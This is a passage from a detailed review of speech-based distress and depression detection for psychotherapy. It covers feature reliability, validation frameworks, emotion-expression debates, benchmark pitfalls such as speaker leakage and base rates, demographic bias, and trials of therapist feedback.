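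The Emotional Speech Dataset (ESD) provided recordings of nine people acting the same 350 sentences in five emotional styles. MSP-Podcast provided spontaneous speech from 99 people, each recorded in at least two podcast episodes. DAIC-WOZ provided interviews with 189 people, along with their depression scores. PTSD-STOP contains video diaries from 219 people who responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. For up to 90 days, they talked about their day and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

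Yeh and colleagues first used the acted sentences to divide the variation in each feature into four parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \sigma^2_{\text{speaker}} + \sigma^2_{\text{word}} + \sigma^2_{\text{speaker} \times \text{word}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}.$$

Suppose people in a group speak at 180 Hz on average. One patient's voice is usually 20 Hz higher, and everyone says "fine" about 5 Hz lower than other words, so her "fine" should be at about 195 Hz. If she regularly says it at 190 Hz, the 5 Hz difference is a personal habit with that word and belongs to the speaker × word part. If she says it at 190 Hz only today, the difference belongs to the rest, which also includes the effects of the sentence, measurement error and perhaps her mood.

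Such habits hardly existed. The researchers calculated how much of a speaker's departure from the expected value recurred when the same word came up again:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{speaker} \times \text{word}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{speaker} \times \text{word}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

A feature needed an *R* above 0.70 to count as repeatable at this level, a threshold set before any estimates were examined. The highest value was 0.16. Such low repeatability is a problem for software that treats the sound of one word as a lasting sign of depression. It matters less for a distress estimate, because a passing feeling should not be expected to appear every time the patient says a word such as "fine".

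Medians over many words were far more consistent. Yeh and colleagues split each person's speech into two halves, compared the medians, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all the speech together. The preset threshold for this estimate was 0.60, and they did not look at symptom scores until a feature had passed.

| Collection | Reliability of speaker averages | Strongest correlation with symptoms |
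|---|---|---|
| ESD, acted sentences | 0.997 or higher | not tested |
| MSP-Podcast | 0.73–0.90 | not tested |
| DAIC-WOZ, interviews | 0.84–0.996 | 0.04 |
| PTSD-STOP, video diaries | 0.975–0.980 | 0.15 |

Only word duration in the MSP-Podcast collection was not reliable enough, because its reliability fell to 0.56 when every recording was weighted equally. In the same collection, pitch and loudness reached a reliability of 0.80 within 10 to 20 words, but pitch range and word duration were still below 0.80 after 200 words. A two-word answer such as "I'm fine" is too short to establish even a person's usual pitch or loudness.

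Some of this reliability comes from things a therapist doesn't care about, such as the difference in pitch between men and women, or the consistent loudness of a person who always uses the same microphone. The DAIC-WOZ figure comes from comparing two halves of one interview, so the room and equipment were the same for both.

None of the correlations with symptoms was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest, 0.15, was between average pitch and PTSD symptoms. The researchers had no data on the diarists' sex, so this correlation may exist only because the women in the group, who have higher voices, also had more symptoms.

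A null result can mean that a study was too small, so Yeh and colleagues also tested which correlations they could rule out. They could exclude correlations of 0.16 or more in DAIC-WOZ, but only 0.26 or more in the diaries. Earlier studies of single vocal features and depression mostly found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, so the diary results don't contradict them.

Low reliability can't explain the weak correlations among the diarists. Their average vocal measures and average symptom scores both had reliabilities of about 0.97, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.29.

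For therapy, it matters more whether a person sounds different on worse days. Yeh and colleagues compared each person's voice, relative to their own average, with their symptoms on the same day, using data from 5,311 days. The four correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.04, and the confidence intervals excluded correlations above 0.07.

Attenuation is harder to rule out here because the high reliabilities are for averages over many days, not for one day's departure from those averages. If the daily departures in voice and in symptoms each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as 0.07. But the symptom ratings can't have been all noise, since the language in the diaries had within-person correlations of 0.21 to 0.30 with daily symptoms. The participants' words contained information about their day that these four features missed.

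The study doesn't rule out a useful distress estimate. Its four features don't include pauses, voice quality or the patterns that a network such as wav2vec 2.0 learns, and results might differ in other languages. More importantly, the ratings covered symptoms over a day or longer, so they can't show whether the voice changes at the moment of distress. But the study does show that a company can't prove its software detects distress just by showing that it gives the same person similar scores each time.

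### What it would take to validate a score

*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, by Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), sets out a widely used framework for checking digital health measures. Verification tests whether the sensor records accurately. *Master protocols in vocal biomarker development to reduce variability* explains that, for a voice measure, engineers would test microphones at different distances and in quiet and noisy rooms. Analytical validation tests whether the algorithm correctly computes the intended quantity, such as pitch or pause length. Clinical validation tests whether the result reflects a meaningful state in the patients it is intended for.

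A system could pass the first two stages and fail the third. It might measure a patient's pitch to within 1 Hz even though her pitch was unrelated to her distress. Passing all three stages would still not show that using the measure helps patients, which Goldsack and colleagues call clinical utility and treat as a separate question.

Goldsack and colleagues also warn against poor reference standards. In one of their examples, researchers compared body-worn motion sensors with a pressure-sensitive mat, and the two agreed poorly on some measures of walking because they worked in fundamentally different ways. Comparing a ten-second clip with a questionnaire about the past two weeks creates a similar mismatch. They caution that testing a new product against an older version of itself adds error, which compounds if developers do this with each new version. CBT-Audio used one audio language model's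 ratings to judge another, and error could compound in the same way if developers did this repeatedly.

Some speech measures have passed part of this evaluation. *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* describes a measure of how precisely people articulate, which correlated at 0.9 with the ratings of speech-language pathologists. Articulation is much easier to measure than distress, because a listener can hear imprecise articulation, whereas a patient can feel distress without showing it. In 2020, no speech measure had been comprehensively evaluated at all three stages, according to the Digital Medicine Society's summary of *Evaluation of Speech-Based Digital Biomarkers* (2020).

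### From content to outcomes

Clinical validation of a distress estimate should start with content validity, which is whether the score covers everything that "distress" is supposed to include. The scale in CBT-Audio, for example, barely covers quiet hopelessness, and software that predicted its scores more accurately would still have that gap.

Agreement with self-report was weak in the voice messages Koch and colleagues studied, and none of the therapy studies tested it moment by moment.

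Even a respectable correlation with self-reported distress might reflect only arousal. Suppose the score correlates at 0.30 with distress and 0.50 with arousal, and distress and arousal correlate at 0.60 with each other. The correlation between score and distress with arousal held constant is

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.50 \times 0.60}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.50^2)(1 - 0.60^2)}} = 0.$$

A score that measures only arousal would contain no information about distress beyond what distress shares with arousal, and it would rise just as much when the patient was excited. Researchers can detect this problem only if they ask patients about arousal as well as distress. They should also ask about tiredness, since a score that rises when the voice is slow and quiet could reflect a bad night's sleep instead.

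The last check is whether the score predicts outcomes, such as whether a patient gets worse or drops out. A score could predict these without measuring distress. In the study of anxious children, a higher and more varied voice was associated with improvement, so software might forecast recovery by detecting engagement. That forecast would be useful, but a therapist who took the score as a measure of distress would misinterpret it.

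These checks also have to match the tool's intended use. *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* notes that tools for following patients over time need data collected over time.

### The dispute over outward signs of emotion

Estimating distress from speech assumes that feelings have outward signs consistent enough for software to learn. Psychologists disagree about this, and the best-known debate is about the face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that people also express anger in many other ways and scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. They concluded that no facial configuration is consistent and specific enough to diagnose an emotion, and that software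 described as reading emotions actually detects facial movements.

*Mapping the Passions*, published alongside that review, objects that testing six emotions does not test expression in general. It argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions in the face, body and voice, and that richer measurements would show more of the connection between expression and feeling. A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, offers some support. It analysed 45,231 facial reactions to emotional videos and found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they felt, despite "massive individual differences" in experience.

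The two sides have drawn opposite conclusions from the same results. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that recorded both feelings and faces. The correlation between the strength of an emotion and the strength of its expected expression averaged 0.30, and they concluded that the six emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that they do, noting that the effects are up to 1.5 times the average in social psychology.

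Both readings are defensible because they concern different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and expressions are connected. But someone who used expressions to guess which of two people felt an emotion more strongly would be right only about 60% of the time, assuming feelings and expressions both follow bell curves. A therapist judging one patient's feelings needs the kind of accuracy that Barrett and colleagues found missing.

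The evidence so far suggests that the voice is no more consistent than the face as a sign of emotion. Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, reviewed nearly 30 years of research and found that findings still differ on how particular emotions sound.

*Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions* (van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri, 2023) is the largest comparison. It combined 24 collections of emotional speech, with 432 speakers from around the world, and reduced the 88 eGeMAPS measurements to seven factors. It then used a statistical model to relate these factors to the intended emotion. The model allowed for a pattern shared by all speakers, plus adjustments for each culture, sex and speaker.

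Some vocal signs of emotion are shared, but they are weak. The shared pattern supplied only 20–25% of the model's prediction, and differences among individual speakers contributed most for every emotion except surprise. A simple version of the model, tested on new speakers, identified 22.7% of emotions correctly, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven options.

Sadness had a fairly distinctive sound, but the shared patterns for fear, happiness and surprise resembled one another. A distress estimate built on those patterns could easily confuse a frightened patient with a delighted one. Much of the speech was acted, and actors may rely on widely shared stereotypes, so real patients could differ from one another even more. The recordings also can't show whether the speakers felt the emotions they expressed.

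### Learning one patient's signs

If people express feelings differently, software might do better by learning how a particular patient sounds when distressed. Barrett and colleagues recommend research along these lines that records the same people repeatedly in many situations and collects their own ratings. A personalised model could do more than correct for a patient's usual pitch; it could learn, for instance, that one patient speaks faster when upset and another goes silent.

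*Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes a system for animating digital characters, found that a single neutral recording of the speaker noticeably improved emotion recognition. Briefly retraining the model on one to three labelled examples of each emotion from that speaker raised accuracy further. *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) proposes personalising without retraining, by including a few examples from the speaker in a speech-language model's input.

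Differences between people could also explain some of the null results. If half of a group speaks louder on bad days and the other half speaks more quietly, the average correlation between loudness and symptoms will be near zero, even though loudness is related to symptoms in every person. Yeh and colleagues' diary results are compatible with this explanation, but equally with the simpler one that these features carry no information about anyone's daily symptoms.

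The main difficulty in therapy is getting examples of distressed speech. An actor can produce an angry sentence on request, but a therapist can't ask a patient to become severely distressed to provide training data. SUDS ratings during exposure exercises could provide labels, although a patient who gives them regularly has already told the therapist what the software is meant to estimate. The software would be most useful between ratings, or with a patient who finds it hard to keep giving them.

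A personal model also needs its own test, on moments not used to train it. With 20 independent rated moments, its correlation with the patient's ratings would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, or about 0.63 with 10. A therapist might need several sessions to collect enough ratings, and by then the way the patient expresses distress may have changed, especially if the treatment is working.

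## Why does accuracy on a benchmark not carry over to a clinic?

A benchmark is a standard set of recordings that researchers use to compare software. Systems that score well on one often do much worse in a clinic, where strong emotion is rarer and harder to hear. Some also score well partly because the benchmark contains clues that a clinic would not provide, such as voices that were also in the training recordings.

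Yeung, He and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, tested three free programs on 65 utterances from real consultations at a spine clinic in Shenzhen, China, 31 by patients and 34 by family members. Trained raters labelled 38 utterances neutral, nine sad, six happy, five fearful, four surprised and three angry. Two of the programs, SenseVoice and FunASR, gave identical answers and got 40 right. The third, emotion2vec+, got 36 right. A program that always answered "neutral" would have got 38 right.

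### One set of answers, four accuracies

Yeung and colleagues calculated accuracy in four ways and got results ranging from 24.6% to 92.5% for the same 40 correct answers. The last column of the table can be calculated from the number of utterances with each label.

| How accuracy is calculated | SenseVoice and FunASR | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of utterances labelled correctly | 61.5% | 58.5% |
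| Six yes-or-no decisions per utterance, one for each emotion, averaged | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The same, with more weight on rare emotions | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| Share of each emotion's utterances detected, averaged over the six emotions | 24.6% | 16.7% |

The 87.2% comes from giving credit for emotions that the software correctly ruled out. If it labels an angry utterance "neutral", it is wrong about anger and about neutrality, but right that the speaker isn't happy, sad, fearful or surprised. The 25 wrong answers therefore count as only 50 wrong decisions out of 390:

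$$1 - \frac{50}{65 \times 6} = 0.872.$$

Giving rare emotions extra weight makes the accuracy figure more misleading here. Only three of the 65 utterances were angry, so software that never labels an utterance "angry" is still right about anger 95% of the time. Because anger is the rarest emotion, that 95% gets the most weight.

The lowest figure is the most informative. SenseVoice and FunASR detected 37 of the 38 neutral utterances, three of the six happy ones and none of the other 21, so their average is (0.974 + 0.5) / 6, or 24.6%. emotion2vec+ detected one sad utterance and no fear or anger. Going by the article's tables, the three happy utterances all came from family members, and the two best programs missed all 15 patient utterances that weren't neutral. (The text of the article gives 12.)

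Some of these misses may be the raters' mistakes. Their median agreement was a kappa of only 0.23, and it was close to zero for fear (0.08) and surprise (0.01). The six labels also did not cover worry or the flat voice of someone in pain. But poor labels can't fully explain the misses, because the best programs still got only 25 right of the 39 utterances on which the raters agreed better.

The study is at best a rough guide to therapy. Its sample of 65 was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61.5% runs from 49% to 73%. The clinic had filmed the consultations, with consent, for educational videos on social media, which may have made people more guarded. The study excluded anyone with a psychological illness. The clips also included the clinician's reply, so the software received both voices.

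### Actors, microphones and recovered patients

Many emotion datasets consist of acted speech. For CASIA, a Mandarin dataset, actors recorded 9,600 utterances in a studio, averaging about 2.6 seconds each. The utterances from the spine clinic averaged 17.7 seconds, long enough for someone to describe a pain, make a joke and ask about surgery. Patients may also try to hide emotions that actors would want listeners to recognise. But Yeung and colleagues' study can't show how much of the problem comes from acting, because the rooms, microphones and mix of emotions also differed.

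The clinician at the spine clinic wore the microphone on a lapel, so the patient was farther from it. The researchers used software to reduce background noise and raised the volume by 10 decibels. This makes the words easier to follow, but noise reduction can also remove breathy or very quiet sounds, which may be among the few signs of distress in a withdrawn patient.

One research group applied the same depression-detection method to laboratory and field recordings. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 91% in the laboratory and 72% in the field. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to test such software in routine care. The two sets of recordings contained different people, so differences in microphones may explain only part of the gap.

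Bauer and colleagues' own test is one of the most realistic. They used 550 telephone interviews with 267 German patients who were in hospital for depression or had recently left. A structured diagnostic interview showed who was currently depressed. Using the voice recordings, the software had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 62%, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. The PHQ-9, a questionnaire that takes about five minutes, reached 73% at its usual cut-off. Adding the speech analysis to depression scales improved on the scales alone by at most one percentage point.

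The task was harder than in many benchmarks, because everyone in the study had been treated for depression. Benchmarks often compare patients with healthy volunteers and leave out people who have partly recovered, but a clinic that monitors patients after treatment will see many of them.

### Rare distress means many false alerts

Suppose that 5% of a patient's turns show high distress, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In 100 turns, it will on average flag four of the five distressed turns. It will also flag 10% of the other 95, which is 9.5 false alerts. The positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that are correct, is

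$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = \frac{4}{4 + 9.5} \approx 0.30.$$

The same detector would look much better on a benchmark with equal numbers of distressed and calm clips.

| Share of turns with high distress | True alerts per 100 turns | False alerts per 100 turns | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
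| 1% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

Overall accuracy is misleading when distress is rare. If 5% of turns show distress, the detector classifies about 89.5% of turns correctly, while a program that never gave an alert would be correct on about 95% but detect no distress.

In a session with 60 patient turns, the therapist would get two or three correct alerts and about six false ones. The false alerts would probably be spread unevenly across patients, since one with a naturally hoarse or high voice might set off the detector every few minutes and another might never do so. For four in five alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99%.

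The same problem would affect the classifier in Iyer and colleagues' helpline study, although its reported accuracy was much higher. In that study, 36% of the stretches of speech showed high distress. At 5%, only about 58% of the alerts would be correct, even if the classifier performed as well on new callers.

These calculations also assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the clinic as on the benchmark. They may differ, because cases are easier to classify in a benchmark with many extreme ones than in a session where most distress is mild.

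### Recognising the speaker instead of the emotion

Researchers often cut each recording into short clips and divide the clips at random, which puts the same people in both the training and the test data. This is a form of data leakage. In a depression dataset, all of a person's clips usually have the same label, so a model can predict the label of a test clip by recognizing a speaker from the training data.

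*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* measures this effect in DAIC-WOZ, the interviews with a virtual character. The researchers trained each model on 5,117 clips and tested it on 714 clips from 38 people. In one version, all the training clips came from other people. In the other, 714 of the training clips were different clips of the same 38 people. A model based on wav2vec 2.0 classified 97.7% of the test clips correctly when its training included clips of those people and 58.7% when it did not.

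Even 58.7% is hardly better than giving every clip the same answer. Another model in the study scored exactly 54.8% in both versions, and its other statistics match what a constant answer would produce. When the researchers tested whether the model trained on the 38 people could tell them apart, it identified the speaker 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

Pattanayak, Kango and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found the same problem in two languages. They cut interviews into three-second clips, each overlapping the next by half, so a random split can put the same 1.5 seconds of audio in both the training and test data. When they kept all of each person's clips in either the training or the test data, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.71 for Mandarin and from 0.89 to 0.64 for English.

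Each actor in an acted dataset performs every emotion, so recognising the speaker isn't enough to identify the emotion. But the software can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) rebuilt seven emotion recognition models from five publications and tested them with familiar and unfamiliar speakers. Accuracy was 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points lower with unfamiliar speakers. The largest drop was from 88.1% to 25.0%, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

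That worst case came from a dataset with only four speakers, so holding one back left at most three for training. Some of the fall therefore reflects a lack of training data rather than memorised voices. Some of the original studies had also made altered copies of their recordings, for instance by shifting the pitch, before dividing them, so the test data could include a copy of a training clip. Even with 107 speakers, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6%. A model built on wav2vec 2.0 lost the least accuracy, falling from 96.8% to 89.9% on one of the small datasets.

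A personalised model is deliberately trained on the patient's own voice. But if all her earlier recordings are labelled "depressed", the model may keep classifying her as depressed after she has recovered.

### When the interviewer gives away the answer

The questions in an interview can also reveal the diagnosis. In DAIC-WOZ, a hidden operator controls the virtual interviewer, Ellie, and chooses follow-up questions based on the participant's answers. If a participant says she has been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asks how long ago and whether she still goes to therapy.

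Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on only the words of the interviewer, Ellie. They report F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number from 0 to 1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. Their best model scored 0.88 with only Ellie's words and 0.85 with only the participants' words. Another model scored 0.84 with all of Ellie's questions, 0.84 with only the second half, and 0.60 with only the first half. Ellie asks most of her questions about past mental health problems in the second half.

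Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same kind of clue in an Italian dataset, where one model scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. They also tested models on 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that they had not used to choose the models' settings. The model that had scored 0.88 from Ellie's words now scored 0.62, and a second model did better with the participants' words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). Luck had probably inflated the earlier scores, because they came from only 35 interviews, which the researchers had also used to pick the best settings. Ellie's questions do contain clues, but these may be less useful than the first study suggested.

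The therapist's speech can also reveal a patient's distress. A therapist who notices that a patient is upset may slow down or say, "That sounds painful." Software that uses the therapist's words as context, as the models in CBT-Audio did, could base its distress estimate on her reaction. It would then perform well on recorded sessions, but its estimates would mostly repeat what she had already noticed, and it would lack this clue when she missed the patient's distress.

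### Tests on new datasets and new patients

Using different speakers for training and testing does not remove every clue that can inflate a model's score. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, combined five depression datasets with 590 speakers of English, Mandarin or Italian. They tried six ways of representing the voice and never tested a model on a person it had trained on. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.73 when all five datasets contributed to both training and testing. When they held back a whole dataset for testing, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.48, no better than guessing.

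One reason is that software can recognise a recording's source and could use it to predict depression. Polak and colleagues' models identified the dataset from the sound with at least 97.5% accuracy, and the share of depressed people ranged from 11% in one dataset to 52% in another.

Suppose there are two datasets of 100 people, one with 10 depressed members and the other with 50. A program gives everyone in the second dataset a higher score and can't tell people within a dataset apart. If we compare each of the 60 depressed people with each of the 140 others, and count ties as half, the AUC is

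$$\frac{50 \times 90 + \tfrac{1}{2}(10 \times 90 + 50 \times 50)}{60 \times 140} \approx 0.74.$$

The program reaches 0.74 with no information about anyone's mood. The same method would give 0.70 on Polak and colleagues' data. Polak and colleagues then removed people until about 19% of those in each dataset were depressed. For one of the speech networks, the gap between the two kinds of test shrank from 0.21 to 0.02. Removing a similar number of people without changing the proportion who were depressed made almost no difference.

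A model can also fail when the language changes. Pattanayak and colleagues trained five models on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, half of them depressed. Three of the models missed all five depressed people. This result is only suggestive, because the sample was so small and the two sets of interviews also differed in format and recording conditions.

Some results are better. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English datasets mostly kept F1 scores above 0.7 to 0.8 on other datasets. But much of this evidence concerns dementia, and one of the dementia datasets contains recordings from another, so the tests were less independent than they appear. The choice of network can also matter a great deal. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025), one speech network reached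 about 46% to 72% accuracy in tests across emotion datasets, while several others mostly reached between 20% and 40%.

The largest test on real calls is also fairly encouraging. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) used calls between members of US health plans and their case managers. The software, from the company Ellipsis Health, analyzed both words and sound. The researchers adjusted it on 1,336 calls, then tested it on 671 calls with other members, whose depression scores they withheld until the software had made its estimates. Its AUC was 0.81, and its concordance with the depression questionnaire fell only slightly, from 0.57 on the first set of calls to 0.54 on the second.

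The new calls came from the same organisation and the same years, so the test doesn't show how well the software would work elsewhere. The software's average error was 4.06 points on a 24-point questionnaire, while always guessing the average score would give an error of about 4.8 if the scores followed a bell curve. The case managers had also asked the depression questions aloud during the calls. The researchers tried to remove that part, but errors in separating the speakers sometimes interfered. The language model also received the case managers' words from the rest of the call, which could contain the same kind of clue as Ellie's questions. Some of the researchers worked for Ellipsis Health.

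### Who gets more of the errors

An average can hide large differences between groups. Bauer and colleagues report their results by sex and age.

| Group | Interviews | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 323 | 73% | 57% |
| Men | 227 | 67% | 68% |
| Age 18–29 | 45 | 92% | 48% |
| Age 30–39 | 72 | 65% | 62% |
| Age 40–49 | 205 | 70% | 65% |
| Age 50–59 | 190 | 67% | 64% |
| Age 60 and over | 38 | 88% | 50% |

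The software labelled the youngest and oldest patients depressed more readily, so it missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. Its balanced accuracy was only slightly higher in these groups than in the others. The figures are also imprecise. If 28% of the youngest group's interviews involved current depression, as in the whole study, the 92% sensitivity is based on about 13 interviews.

The software also gave women more false alarms and missed depression slightly more often in men. The 6-point difference in sensitivity could easily be chance, since a study would need about 900 depressed people of each sex to detect a difference of that size reliably. But Kintsugi's screening tool, tested on far more people, also missed depression more often in men.

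Emotion recognition does not consistently favour one sex. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, report signs of gender bias in two widely used speech networks. In *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), results for the same training method include a score 17 points higher for men on happiness and one 20 points higher for women on sadness. A clinic therefore couldn't correct the scores by raising or lowering every score for one sex.

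Training data rarely includes older people. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only five of 92 datasets included anyone aged 65 or over. Most clinical speech data is in English, according to *Responsible development of clinical speech AI*. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes one word from another, and Yeung and colleagues warn that software developed for other languages may mistake these changes in pitch for emotion.

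Accents and speech disorders cause errors before any scoring begins. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier findings that speech software does worse with some accents and dialects, with children's and older people's voices, and with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles. A system that scores the transcript will include these errors in its estimate of distress. One that scores the sound could mistake a patient's permanently slow or slurred speech for a sign of low mood.

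There is little evidence on race, and Karlin and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity. They grouped members by the social conditions in their neighbourhoods, and agreement with the questionnaire fell from 0.61 in the least disadvantaged group to 0.44 in the most disadvantaged, which had only 51 people. Yet they list the AUC as 0.81 for every subgroup of every kind. Separately calculated values would be very unlikely to all match, so these figures aren't good evidence of equal performance.

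*Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) investigates gender and race bias in software that detects anxiety and depression. One remedy it examines is to use the vocal features that reveal least about a speaker's demographic group. For distress, this could also remove useful information, because pitch, the most consistent vocal sign of stress, reveals a lot about a speaker's sex.

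Physical illness makes scores harder to interpret. *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (2026) found lower performance when the software had to detect depression among people with cognitive impairment. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) had too few patients with depressive symptoms to train a model on, so it used DAIC-WOZ for training and kept the patients for testing. Other developers will often face the same shortage and will then train their software without examples of how depression sounds in someone whose illness already affects speech.

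Medication can change a patient's voice without changing how distressed they are. Sedatives can slow or slur speech, some antipsychotics cause stiffness and tremor, and many antidepressants dry the mouth. A new prescription could therefore shift a patient's scores from one week to the next, even with a perfect baseline recorded before the prescription. Bauer and colleagues studied patients who had been in hospital for depression, many of whom were probably taking medication, but they compared errors only by sex and age, not by medication.

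### What a sound test would need

A test of a live distress estimate should use complete sessions from clinics that played no part in developing the software. The software should score every patient turn, including the mumbled and ambiguous ones. The developers should finalize the software and the alert threshold before the test, and someone else should hold the reference labels, as Karlin and colleagues' partners did with the questionnaire scores. The labels should include patients' own ratings of particular moments and ratings from several listeners.

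Researchers should compare the software's results with those of simple alternatives, including a constant guess, the transcript without the sound, and the therapist's own estimate. If the software uses the therapist's words, researchers should also test it without those words. They should also report false alerts per session, which a therapist can picture more easily than an AUC.

Measuring the software's sensitivity requires many speaking turns because distress is rare. If the software detects about 80% of distressed turns, researchers would need roughly 62 such turns to measure that sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. If 5% of turns are distressed, they would need about 1,230 turns in total, or 20 sessions of 60 turns. But they would need more because one patient's turns tend to resemble one another. If each patient contributed three distressed turns, and the software's results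 on them had a correlation of 0.3, the required number would rise by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6. The researchers would then need about 33 patients for a single overall figure, and a similar number in each group for which they wanted a separate figure.

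## Does showing therapists such scores help patients, and what could go wrong?

Nobody seems to have tested whether patients do better when their therapists see distress estimates from speech. A brief search of PubMed and arXiv in December 2026 found no trial that gave therapists such estimates and measured how their patients fared. The search did not include trial registries, so a trial may be under way. In May 2026, Faust and colleagues, who scored the emotion in patients' words, still described showing trainees a chart of the scores as future research.

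Trials of other kinds of feedback give some idea of what to expect. Feedback from patients' questionnaires helps patients a little on average. Feedback on therapists' skills can improve those skills, but there is little evidence that it helps patients.

### The closest trial

Vahia, Kimball and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Data From Text Messages and Email Into Psychotherapy*, tested feedback based on what patients had written to other people. They randomly assigned 101 patients with depression or anxiety at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts to therapy with or without this feedback. Before each session, a research assistant met the patient online and had them search their messages for 12 words related to their moods. The therapist could see the results on a dashboard.

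Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 0.62 points more in the group with message data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.87 points better to 1.62 points worse, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm. Anxiety hardly differed between the groups. The only significant benefit was for pain, one of eight aspects of health and quality of life that the researchers compared. If there were no real effects, eight independent comparisons would still have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

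Therapists in both groups saw the patients' depression and anxiety questionnaires, so the trial tested whether the messages added anything to the questionnaires. A distress estimate would also have to add something to them in any clinic that already uses them. Therapists with access to more information took more clinical actions, but their patients did not have better outcomes. A therapist may therefore find a score interesting and act on it without helping the patient.

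### Feedback from questionnaires

Researchers have studied feedback from questionnaires far more thoroughly than feedback from speech. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the meta-analyses, the largest of which covers 58 studies. On average, feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen patient with feedback would do better than a randomly chosen patient without it about 54% of the time. Feedback also reduced dropout, with an odds ratio of 1.19 in favor of feedback, which would lower a 20% dropout rate to about 17%.

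A trial would need about 700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and Vahia and colleagues had about 50.

When patients are doing worse than expected, showing therapists the scores helps more if the therapists also get guidance on how to respond. The effect for these patients was 0.17 in the largest meta-analysis, but 0.35 to 0.49 with support tools such as extra questionnaires and instructions for dealing with common problems. According to de Jong and colleagues, some recent studies found no benefit from warning signals alone and suggest that these can be demoralising. A distress estimate of 4 is such a signal, since it comes with no guidance on what to do.

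Even the small average effect may be an overestimate, because in most of the trials the questionnaire that supplied the feedback also measured the outcome. Patients who knew that their therapist would see their answers may have wanted to report progress. In *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders*, patients in groups with feedback improved less on depressive symptoms than patients in groups without it. Yet 71% of the patients and 66% of the therapists wanted to use the feedback tool in future, so their wish to use it is poor evidence that it works.

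Speech estimates may also help less than questionnaires, because they come from a voice the therapist has just heard. A questionnaire can reveal things the patient has not said aloud, such as how she slept or whether she felt lonely on Sunday. Speech estimates might still help over a longer period. De Jong and colleagues describe a trial in which therapists who received warnings and support tools became less optimistic about their patients by the tenth session, while the patients' outcomes improved. A chart of distress over several weeks could correct a therapist's optimism in a similar way, if the estimates were accurate enough.

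### Feedback on therapists' skills

Other software analyses session recordings to give therapists feedback on their work. The most positive trial, by Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues (2023, *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions*), tested a platform from Eleos Health. The platform transcribes sessions, shows therapists which CBT techniques they used, charts patients' questionnaires and drafts the notes. Forty-seven patients took part, and 16 in each group provided outcomes. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

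| Measure and group | Start | 1 month | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, with Eleos | 9.10 | 7.80 | 6.00 |
| Depression, usual care | 8.38 | 5.89 | 6.70 |
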